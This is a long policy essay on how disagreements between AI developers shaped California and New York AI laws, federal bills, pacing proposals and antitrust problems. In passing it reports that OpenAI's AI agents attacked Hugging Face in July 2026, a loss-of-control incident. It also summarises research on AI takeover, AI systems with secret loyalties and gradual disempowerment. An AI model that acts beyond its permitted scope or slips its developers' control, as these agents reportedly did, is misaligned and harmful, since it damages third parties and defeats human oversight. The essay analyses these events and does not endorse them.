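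Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, is more suspicious of the timing. When Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with his staff, OpenAI was dealing with resignations as well as the break-in. It was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company with too few chips gives up less by training fewer models, because it can use the chips to serve customers. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, similarly suggests that it may be hard to win support for a race costing billions.

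OpenAI's pause still came before Amodei's essay and before any rival had promised to match it. The chip shortage may have made the decision easier, but the break-in alone was a strong reason to stop and find out what had gone wrong.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had a blunter objection to the leaders who signed the pacing statement: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories answered that stopping alone is too risky for anyone. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that companies had to coordinate "to survive", by which he meant the survival of humanity. Grey and Peel, by contrast, feared for their class or their party. People who share Gao's view have both moral and self-interested reasons to support a slowdown, and would consider it worthwhile even if it left Anthropic or OpenAI in the lead.

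## Have disagreements among AI developers changed law or company conduct?

California's legislature passed two bills on the most capable AI models, both introduced by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first in 2024 and signed the second in 2025. AI developers disagreed about both bills, so a split among them can't by itself explain why only one became law.

### The bill that failed

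Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that national security was a matter for the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also expressed concerns. Elon Musk supported the bill but described it as a "tough call", according to Fortune (2024).

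Anthropic took a position in between, offering to support the bill if legislators changed it. They adopted many of its amendments, dropping a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and cutting back the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom in an August letter that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It still thought the deadlines for reporting incidents were too short and the protections for whistleblowers too broad. The Nation (2024) pointed out that Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, belonged to TechNet, a trade group that was lobbying against the bill.

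About 120 current and former staff of leading AI developers backed California's AI safety bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports that 37 of them worked for companies that opposed it: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe to act. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which might give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied strict standards even to their most basic uses.

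A more supportive letter from Anthropic probably wouldn't have saved SB 1047, because OpenAI, the US Chamber of Commerce and senior Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi would still have opposed it. But the split did change the bill's contents, as Wiener gave up some of the state's powers in return for Anthropic's hesitant, partial support. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both left OpenAI, preferred Anthropic's approach to OpenAI's but disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024).

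### The bill that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. In June 2025, they recommended that companies disclose more about their risks and safety practices. In July, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, around their advice, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with its new rules if the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators allowed only part of this, letting the state accept federal rules in place of its own if they were at least as strict.

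Legislators narrowed the bill again on 5 September to reduce opposition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes and compared the amended bill with SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Same computing threshold, but most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
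| Main duty | Take safety precautions, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| State oversight | A new board that could update the rules | Reports to the state's emergency office, with changes to the rules left to legislators |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat offence | $1 million |

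SB 1047 would have allowed a $30 million fine for a second offence involving a model that took $100 million of computing to train. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that just meets the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the bill was last narrowed, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Meta called the law "a positive step", while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

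Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't explain why he signed SB 53. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 used the same computing threshold and exempted more companies from its main duties. SB 53 differed mainly in requiring much less of developers. It also followed the report he had commissioned, so a second veto would have been awkward.

The endorsement may still have helped. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed, which made it harder to argue that the law would drive companies out of California. Its head of policy, Jack Clark, told KQED that Anthropic had helped "bring industry to the table", so the company may have influenced the bill's text before endorsing it. But Newsom would probably have signed this version even if Anthropic had stayed neutral, though he might not have if every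 developer had fought it as hard as most of them fought SB 1047.

Anthropic also endorsed less in SB 53 than it had once thought necessary. In 2024 it warned Newsom that a law that only required disclosure would let companies publish very weak safety plans and risk nothing worse than public disapproval. It wanted a second incentive, such as greater liability for catastrophes. SB 53 lets the state fine a company for breaking its own plan, but sets no standard for the plan's quality. Amodei told KQED that the precise tests in the earlier bill might have quickly gone out of date. That is a fair objection to fixed tests, but it is less convincing as an objection to greater liability.

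Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observes that the state would rarely catch a company breaking its safety commitments unless an insider spoke up. Yet late amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, which now apply to employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, describes how these limits weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

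### An incident the law did not cover

Legislators had also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. When a company loses control of a model, SB 53 generally requires a report only if somebody is hurt or killed, or if the harm is catastrophic. The law did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, and Wiener called that omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

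In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the state to require better security and to make developers watch for serious incidents while training and testing models. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, said the cost of these measures could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Most of the law's duties apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, so this would mainly be a danger if California lowered it.

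OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, leaving little time to act on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, as saying that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails".

The attack on Hugging Face probably did more than Anthropic's example to change OpenAI's position. Anthropic had supported the law for almost a year by the time of the attack, but OpenAI asked for a tougher one only afterwards. The attack also led to legal pressure that did not depend on a rival developer. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported that month.

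### New York, Illinois and OpenAI's plan for Congress

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That bill would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) contrasted the New York bill with California's law, which had lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

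New York then made similar concessions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, with fines of $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. New York would probably have passed some law without Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, since its legislators had passed their bill three months before the endorsement. California's weaker law may even have made it easier to weaken New York's bill, by providing a model to copy.

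Illinois was working on its own law, SB 315, when OpenAI published a plan for Congress on 2 June 2026. The plan proposed that Congress adopt the rules these three states had in common and then override state laws on the same risks, which OpenAI called "reverse federalism". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the plan clause by clause. The plan included annual independent audits, which California had dropped from SB 53, and a compulsory government test before each release. But the government could not stop a release if a model did badly, and the developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline.

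Khan's main worry was that the public could be left for a time without a working state or federal law. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but a federal agency might need years to work out how to test for some of the dangers, such as loss of control.

Eight days later, Anthropic published its own plan, modelled on aircraft certification. The two companies now agreed that the government should test frontier models, but only Anthropic wanted it to have the power to stop them.

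OpenAI's position had changed considerably since the previous summer, when it wanted California to accept voluntary agreements as compliance. State legislators deserve much of the credit, because three states with different laws gave a national company good reason to want a single national law. Anthropic helped pass one of those state laws, but companies often ask for national rules once states start to regulate, as the makers of cooling gases did.

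### Rival political funds

Developers and their allies also took the dispute into elections. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a network of political funds opposed to strict state regulation, launched with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The network's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

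In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation was at most a fifth of what the group's opponents had started with, but it meant that politicians who wanted regulation could hope for money from the industry too.

Both networks had supported candidates from both parties, and voters were choosing on many issues besides AI, so the Democrats' victory in the November midterms was not a clear win for either side. The state laws provide slightly better evidence. Hochul signed the RAISE Act and Illinois enacted SB 315 after Leading the Future had announced its campaign fund, so the money did not stop these laws, though it may have discouraged legislators in other states from proposing tougher ones.

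### The Pentagon finds another supplier

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a company could change government policy by refusing to cooperate. In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and insisted on the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic held firm, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude it from defence contracts.

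Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to refuse the same demands. Altman said he shared Anthropic's concerns, but within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics objected that it relied too much on existing law, which might permit some of the surveillance that Anthropic feared. Within days OpenAI added clearer language against spying on Americans, and Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Anthropic's refusal and the reaction to it probably caused this change, since OpenAI had been content with the earlier terms until people compared the two companies. The change was small compared with the Pentagon's success in replacing a supplier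 that had set conditions.

Courts have reached different conclusions about two versions of the designation, made under separate laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

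If the appeals ruling stands, other developers will have to weigh the risk of a similar designation before setting conditions on how the government uses their models. So far, Anthropic's refusal has affected the wording of a competitor's contract but not the Pentagon's position.

### Competitors who want to slow down together

On 3 September 2026 the legislators behind the three state laws called on developers to negotiate a pacing agreement with one another that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They did not think governments could do this fast enough. Amodei published his first essay on pacing nine days later.

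President Trump rejected pacing the next day, despite support for it from Amodei, Altman and Musk. He told reporters that guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising dangers "that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there.

American companies also risk breaking antitrust law if they privately agree to slow down, though they can generally lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less or improve their products more slowly, because customers then pay more or get something worse. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let rivals discuss safety. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, refused to support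 protection from antitrust law for the companies. European developers would find it even harder to get permission, because the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported that month. Public support is not necessarily an agreement, and the companies had not yet settled on common terms. But even if the lawsuit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage detailed talks.

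Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify that companies may share information about a dangerous flaw, for example, without allowing them to agree on how fast to train new models. It might therefore help with safety standards more than with the pace of development.

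Developers can act separately without a waiver. Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators and give them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Altman quickly promised to match this, which is the clearest sign in these episodes that one developer's choice changed what another was willing to promise.

OpenAI had other reasons to invite outside evaluators. In August METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved during the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI was trying to repair its reputation. Without Anthropic's example, it might still have invited more evaluators that autumn, but it probably would not have promised employee-like access so quickly.

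No federal law yet requires either company to keep its promise. SB 53 could provide some protection, because it requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to follow the safety plans they publish. If a company wrote the promised access into its plan, California could fine it for not providing that access, though the fine would be small for a company like OpenAI. The company could still revise its plan, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days, which would make it harder to withdraw the access quietly.

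### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in how much they would require of developers:

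- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

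All three proposals are closer to Anthropic's position than to OpenAI's on the two points that most divided the developers in June. They would let the government block a release, and they would leave stronger state laws in force. The SAFE AI Act also resembles Amodei's call for resident evaluators and limits on the pace of progress. If the developers had lobbied together for OpenAI's plan, members of Congress might have found it harder to propose anything stronger.

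That is only a resemblance, however. Legislators had their own reasons to want these powers after the attack on Hugging Face, and the states had defended their right to regulate for years. The government could also already restrain a developer without a new law or the industry's consent. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as Lawfare reported in October. A new law would give the government a more regular procedure for such decisions and might give companies a clearer way to challenge them.

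Divisions among AI companies have not yet produced enough votes to pass any of the three bills. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, and Trump could veto whatever Congress passed. Companies that supported the 2009 climate bill similarly failed to win over Republican senators. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its session ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

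## Do the historical conditions hold for AI developers?

Earlier splits helped reformers most when defectors controlled something irreplaceable, outside pressure had made the old position hard to maintain, a reform was ready, defectors had somewhere safe to go, and the split lasted until somebody enforced the change. AI developers face strong outside pressure, and Congress has bills it could pass. The other three conditions are harder to meet. For example, a defecting AI company is less likely to be irreplaceable because its customers can usually find another.

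### What one developer can withhold

OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order to drop Anthropic, so a single developer can't deny the government much. If a company closed, its customers and many of its researchers would go to its rivals.

The forum post *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues for closing even though the company could then do no more safety research. Its author doubts that such research does much to prevent an AI takeover. Alternatively, the company could spend its entire budget on safety research and global coordination until the money ran out. Either course would attract attention without stopping the remaining companies.

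A developer has information about its own models that nobody else can supply, much as Liggett had its lawyers' notes. A joint slowdown also needs the consent of every leading company, so any one of them can prevent it, but none can bring it about alone. If OpenAI refuses to slow down, for example, extra caution at Anthropic can't make up for it.

### Why neither company slows down alone

Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The values below, on a scale from 0 to 10, are invented.

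| Company A | Company B | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 7 | 7 |
| Slows | Races | 1 | 9 (6 if it fears its own AI) |
| Races | Slows | 9 (6 if it fears its own AI) | 1 |
| Races | Races | 3 | 3 |

If B slows, A gets 7 by slowing too and 9 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 3 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 3 each, though both would prefer to slow together and get 7 each.

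A company that expects to lose control of what it builds might value winning at only 6 instead of 9. It would then want to slow down if its rival did and race if its rival raced, so the two companies would need only to trust each other. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. He thinks it can be, so winning presumably still appeals to him.

Real companies can also choose how much to slow down. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's six-week delay suggest that a leading company will give up some time without waiting for others, though it may not give up much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, ridicules Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next. He supposes that six more generations of models separate a take-off in self-improvement from a critical level of ability.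 Even if every wait delayed the next model by the full 14 days, the six waits would add only 84 days.

### Inspectors, penalties and pledges

A law can make racing less attractive by penalizing it. A penalty of 3 would cut the reward for racing from 9 to 6 against a company that slows, and from 3 to 0 against one that races. Slowing would then be better whatever the other company does. Any penalty above 2 is enough if inspectors catch every violation, but if they catch only half, the penalty has to exceed 4.

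Inspection can help even without a penalty, because companies can respond to what they learn. Suppose the values in the table are for one quarter, and a company that catches its rival racing will race from then on. Over eight quarters, a company that keeps the agreement gets 56. One that cheats from the start and is found out after a quarter gets 9 in the first quarter and 3 in each of the other seven, for a total of 30. It would get more than 56 only if its cheating stayed hidden for at least six quarters.

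This works only if a company can't win the race by cheating briefly. If AI systems that improve AI could turn three months of secret work into a permanent lead, inspectors would have to detect the cheating within weeks. Amodei says placing evaluators inside each company is the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

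Promises without inspection or penalties don't change developers' incentives. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies including OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to halt development of their most advanced models if the risks passed certain thresholds. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the pledge had no legal force and didn't define the thresholds.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to organise a pause:

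- developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure;
- they agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions;
- they share one auditor, and all pause if any model fails its tests;
- the law makes them test for dangerous capabilities and pause if they find any.

A shared auditor makes cheating harder, and a law can also punish it. A law would also avoid the antitrust problem. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this problem could apply even to a pause that outsiders verify.

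Companies could also make conditional pledges, in which each promises to slow down if the other does. Such a pledge may be enough if both fear their own AI, because neither wants to race against a company that has slowed. If winning is still worth 9, each has reason to sign and then cheat, so the pledge also needs inspectors or a penalty. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment on the pacing statement that he would like developers to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

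### Rivals outside the agreement

An agreement between American companies would not bind Chinese ones. In September Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states (quoted in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A six-month American lead would disappear in a year if American companies halved their speed and Chinese companies maintained theirs. The lead might last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would have less to copy.

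Open weights add people and groups who can't be asked to sign an agreement. But building a new frontier model still takes far more computing than running an old one, so governments could try to limit the largest training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to do this. The coalition would also restrict dangerous research while leaving people free to use today's safer systems. Because the two governments don't trust each other, much of the plan depends on verification.

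Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Amodei suggests starting with easier agreements. Governments might first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then agree to test models before release, and only later limit self-improvement. He compares that limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the same reporters that the cooperation a slowdown needs is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

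No court can fine the United States or China for breaking a treaty, so each would have to rely on detecting the other's violations early and responding. According to Amodei, the two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Staff who refuse to do the work

Skilled employees may be harder to replace than the company they work for. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, estimates that there are only hundreds of elite engineers and data scientists in AI. If enough of them withheld their work, the industry could lose one of its pillars of support.

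One proposal is that worried employees should refuse particular tasks, such as making models more capable, but stay in their jobs unless fired. They would keep jobs that might otherwise go to less careful people, and firing them could upset colleagues the company needs. Research on democratic backsliding seems to support this approach, since officials who refused to cooperate succeeded more often than those who only protested.

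But a company can respond to a refusal by giving the employee harmless work and waiting for a better excuse to fire them. Employees would also have to decide which tasks are harmful, which is difficult when the same research can make a model both safer and more useful. Outsiders might never hear about a refusal, but a resignation is easy to understand. Coxon's departure from Anthropic drew national news coverage and prompted Evan Hubinger, who stayed, to say publicly that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

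The evidence from governments may also not apply to companies. Opponents of an authoritarian ruler can face violence, while an AI researcher usually can't be jailed for speaking out. Those who favour refusal reply that the data cover elected governments, where most defectors risked their careers and friendships, as AI researchers do. That answers the objection about danger, but a manager can often give an engineer's task to a colleague, while an election official may hold a legal power that nobody else can use in time.

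Researchers would be harder to replace if they refused together. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers at every leading developer pledge to stop advancing AI for at least K months. The pledge would take effect only if at least N employees at each company signed, so nobody would have to go first. A similar pledge would let all ten ministers leave at once in the cabinet where each was waiting for one colleague to resign.

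Requiring signatures at every company protects those who sign, but it also lets one company's staff block the plan by not signing. That could easily happen at Musk's AI company, where no employees signed even the much milder pacing statement. A commenter on the pledge proposal expects less trustworthy developers to be only two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need their researchers to join too.

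AI is also taking over more of the work that employees could refuse to do. In June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. People still decide what to build and check whether it works, so this doesn't mean Anthropic could manage without 80 percent of its engineers. According to the pledge proposal, developers still need their researchers, though the researchers may be losing their chance to have a major effect.

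### Power that needs fewer people

Soldiers, officials and workers could lose the same leverage. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators have always needed many people to fight and administer for them. A leader whose AI systems could do this work would have less to fear from someone like General Xu, who refused to march on Beijing. Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group that keeps the most powerful systems to itself.

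Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), but their scenario doesn't require a coup. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, a government could neglect its citizens more easily, as some oil-rich states already do. Ferguson cites the historian Matthew Lowenstein, who compares people in this position to horses. Britain had 3.3 million horses in 1911, but its farms were using only 21,000 by 1965.

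Unlike horses, people can vote and own property, and they can write rules before they lose their economic value. Another reply, from the AI policy specialist Séb Krier, is that people will keep a comparative advantage as long as a human working with AI achieves even slightly more than AI alone. That might guarantee some useful work, but a person who adds very little would have little leverage in threatening to stop working.

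Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest ones. These measures would replace some of the protection that disobedient soldiers now provide, but only if the people who control the training could not secretly remove them. For now, AI also depends on electricians, builders and chip factories, so people outside the AI companies can still withhold some of the cooperation it needs.

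### How strong is the outside pressure?

The public already supports regulation. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 percent of Americans, including almost 80 percent of Trump voters, said AI needed to be regulated. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025. By September 2026, according to Berkowitz, legislators were pleading with the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI. Berkowitz thinks that publicly putting safety first may be the developers' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

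Many voters would also lose money if investors lost confidence in AI. Axios reports that about 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth is in shares. A slowdown could therefore turn some of the people who say they want one against it.

Campaigners disagree about how to use public concern. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht (2025) argues that a mass movement needs a simple demand it can keep for years, but useful AI policy changes with the technology. For example, the campaign group PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, an OpenAI model that later systems have far surpassed. Leicht also fears that politicians will dismiss genuine public support if they think activists organised it.

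Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, is encouraged by how quickly the abolitionists changed public opinion. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that they needed 20 years to end even the slave trade, which would be too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. A new campaign called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Much of the pressure in 2026 seems to have come from two events that no movement had planned, the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation.

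### Bills without inspectors

Reformers have proposals, but the government isn't ready to carry them out. The federal office that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson thinks is less than one senior researcher earns at a top developer.

Defecting is riskier for companies than for AI researchers. Researchers can usually find other work, and several former employees of the developers have started safety organisations. Anthropic lost government business when it set conditions on military use, and chatbot subscribers sued it and its rivals for publicly supporting a slowdown. Investors can also punish companies for caution. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

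It is too early to know whether the split will last. DuPont spent about two decades defending and then replacing CFCs, but several AI developers have changed their positions within months. Most of the SAFE AI Act could not take effect before mid-2028 because of its 18-month delay. If Amodei is right that AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet well before then, developers would have to restrain themselves voluntarily for more than a year before most of the law applied.

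### Who would write the rules

Developers who ask for regulation may end up writing it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan because it would let a few powerful companies from one country set the standards and pace for everyone. He told those companies not to write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", as Huamani and Chan report. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

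A sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma would also refuse to slow down much alone, so Sacks's test would be unfair to it. Both companies have slowed down a little, which is some evidence against his suspicion, though a company could also accept a short delay to win favourable rules.

The details of a rule are a better guide. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's does, would hold back the leaders and give others time to catch up, so a leader seeking protection from competitors would have little reason to choose it. Requiring expensive tests from every developer would do more to protect large companies.

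It also matters who does the checking. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies make their commitments firm and public, independent auditing will remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Ferguson quotes the political scientist Andy Hall, who thinks industry self-regulation works when assessors are independent and expert, refusing to take part is costly, most companies join, and regulators, insurers or courts stand behind it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed the voluntary White House accord in September. The accord meets Hall's condition of broad participation but does little to make leaving costly.

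### When the critics are divided

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, are more concerned about divisions among AI's critics. Artists and writers who have lost work to AI have had little help from people whose jobs it may threaten later. Campaigners against present harms also argue with those who fear future ones.

In their model, critics and companies fight a series of battles. If one side splits into more groups, each group is weaker, but the other side has more groups to defeat. If there are *m* groups of critics and *n* groups of companies, and the companies' total strength is *s* times the critics', the critics' chance of winning each battle is 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*). The table applies this formula to an industry that starts out four times as strong as its critics.

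| Critics | Companies | Critics' chance of final victory |
|---|---|---|
| United | United | 20% |
| Two groups | United | 12% |
| United | Two groups | 14% |
| United | Ten groups | 60% |
| United, and joined by a company with a quarter of the industry's strength | United | 40% |

Park and Tegmark prove that when the companies are strong enough, the critics do best by uniting completely. Dividing the companies in two makes each half easier to beat, but the critics have to beat both, so their overall chance of winning falls. The last row adds a defector, which the original model doesn't include. When one company changes sides, the critics' chance doubles, because they gain that company's strength and their opponents lose it.

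People may still refuse to unite, because joining a coalition means giving something up. In this example, unity raises the critics' chance of winning by about 8 percentage points, so victory has to be worth about 13 times as much to people as what they give up by joining. People may stay out because they care little about the future, underestimate the harm or expect to benefit from AI. They may also think the critics are certain to lose, or certain to win without them.

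Park and Tegmark collect remarks by AI leaders that could encourage each of these attitudes, but acknowledge that the remarks don't prove the leaders intended to divide anyone. They also describe Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter charity founded by packaging companies, which encouraged people to blame litter on individuals instead of on packaging. These examples show that companies can benefit from divided critics, but not how often this happens, and nobody has measured the strengths and costs needed to apply the model.

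### Disagreement or agreement?

Whether reformers should want developers to disagree depends on their goal. To pass a law, they don't need every company's support. If one developer says it can accept a rule, the others will find it harder to call the rule impossible. That developer can also explain to legislators where a rival's proposal is weak. Reformers gain much less from two developers that compete for customers but both oppose regulation.

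A slowdown needs more agreement among developers, for the same reason that Birmingham's shopkeepers had to desegregate together. But developers may find it easiest to agree on weak terms, and if they all defend those terms, legislators won't hear from the best-informed critics.

Reformers would therefore gain most if developers agreed that they must slow down but kept arguing in public about the terms. Developers roughly reached that position in the autumn of 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceX endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, but OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about what to limit and whether the government should be able to block a release. A law could make their general agreement binding before they settle the details, but it would have to pass Congress and then get either the president's signature or enough votes to override his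 veto.
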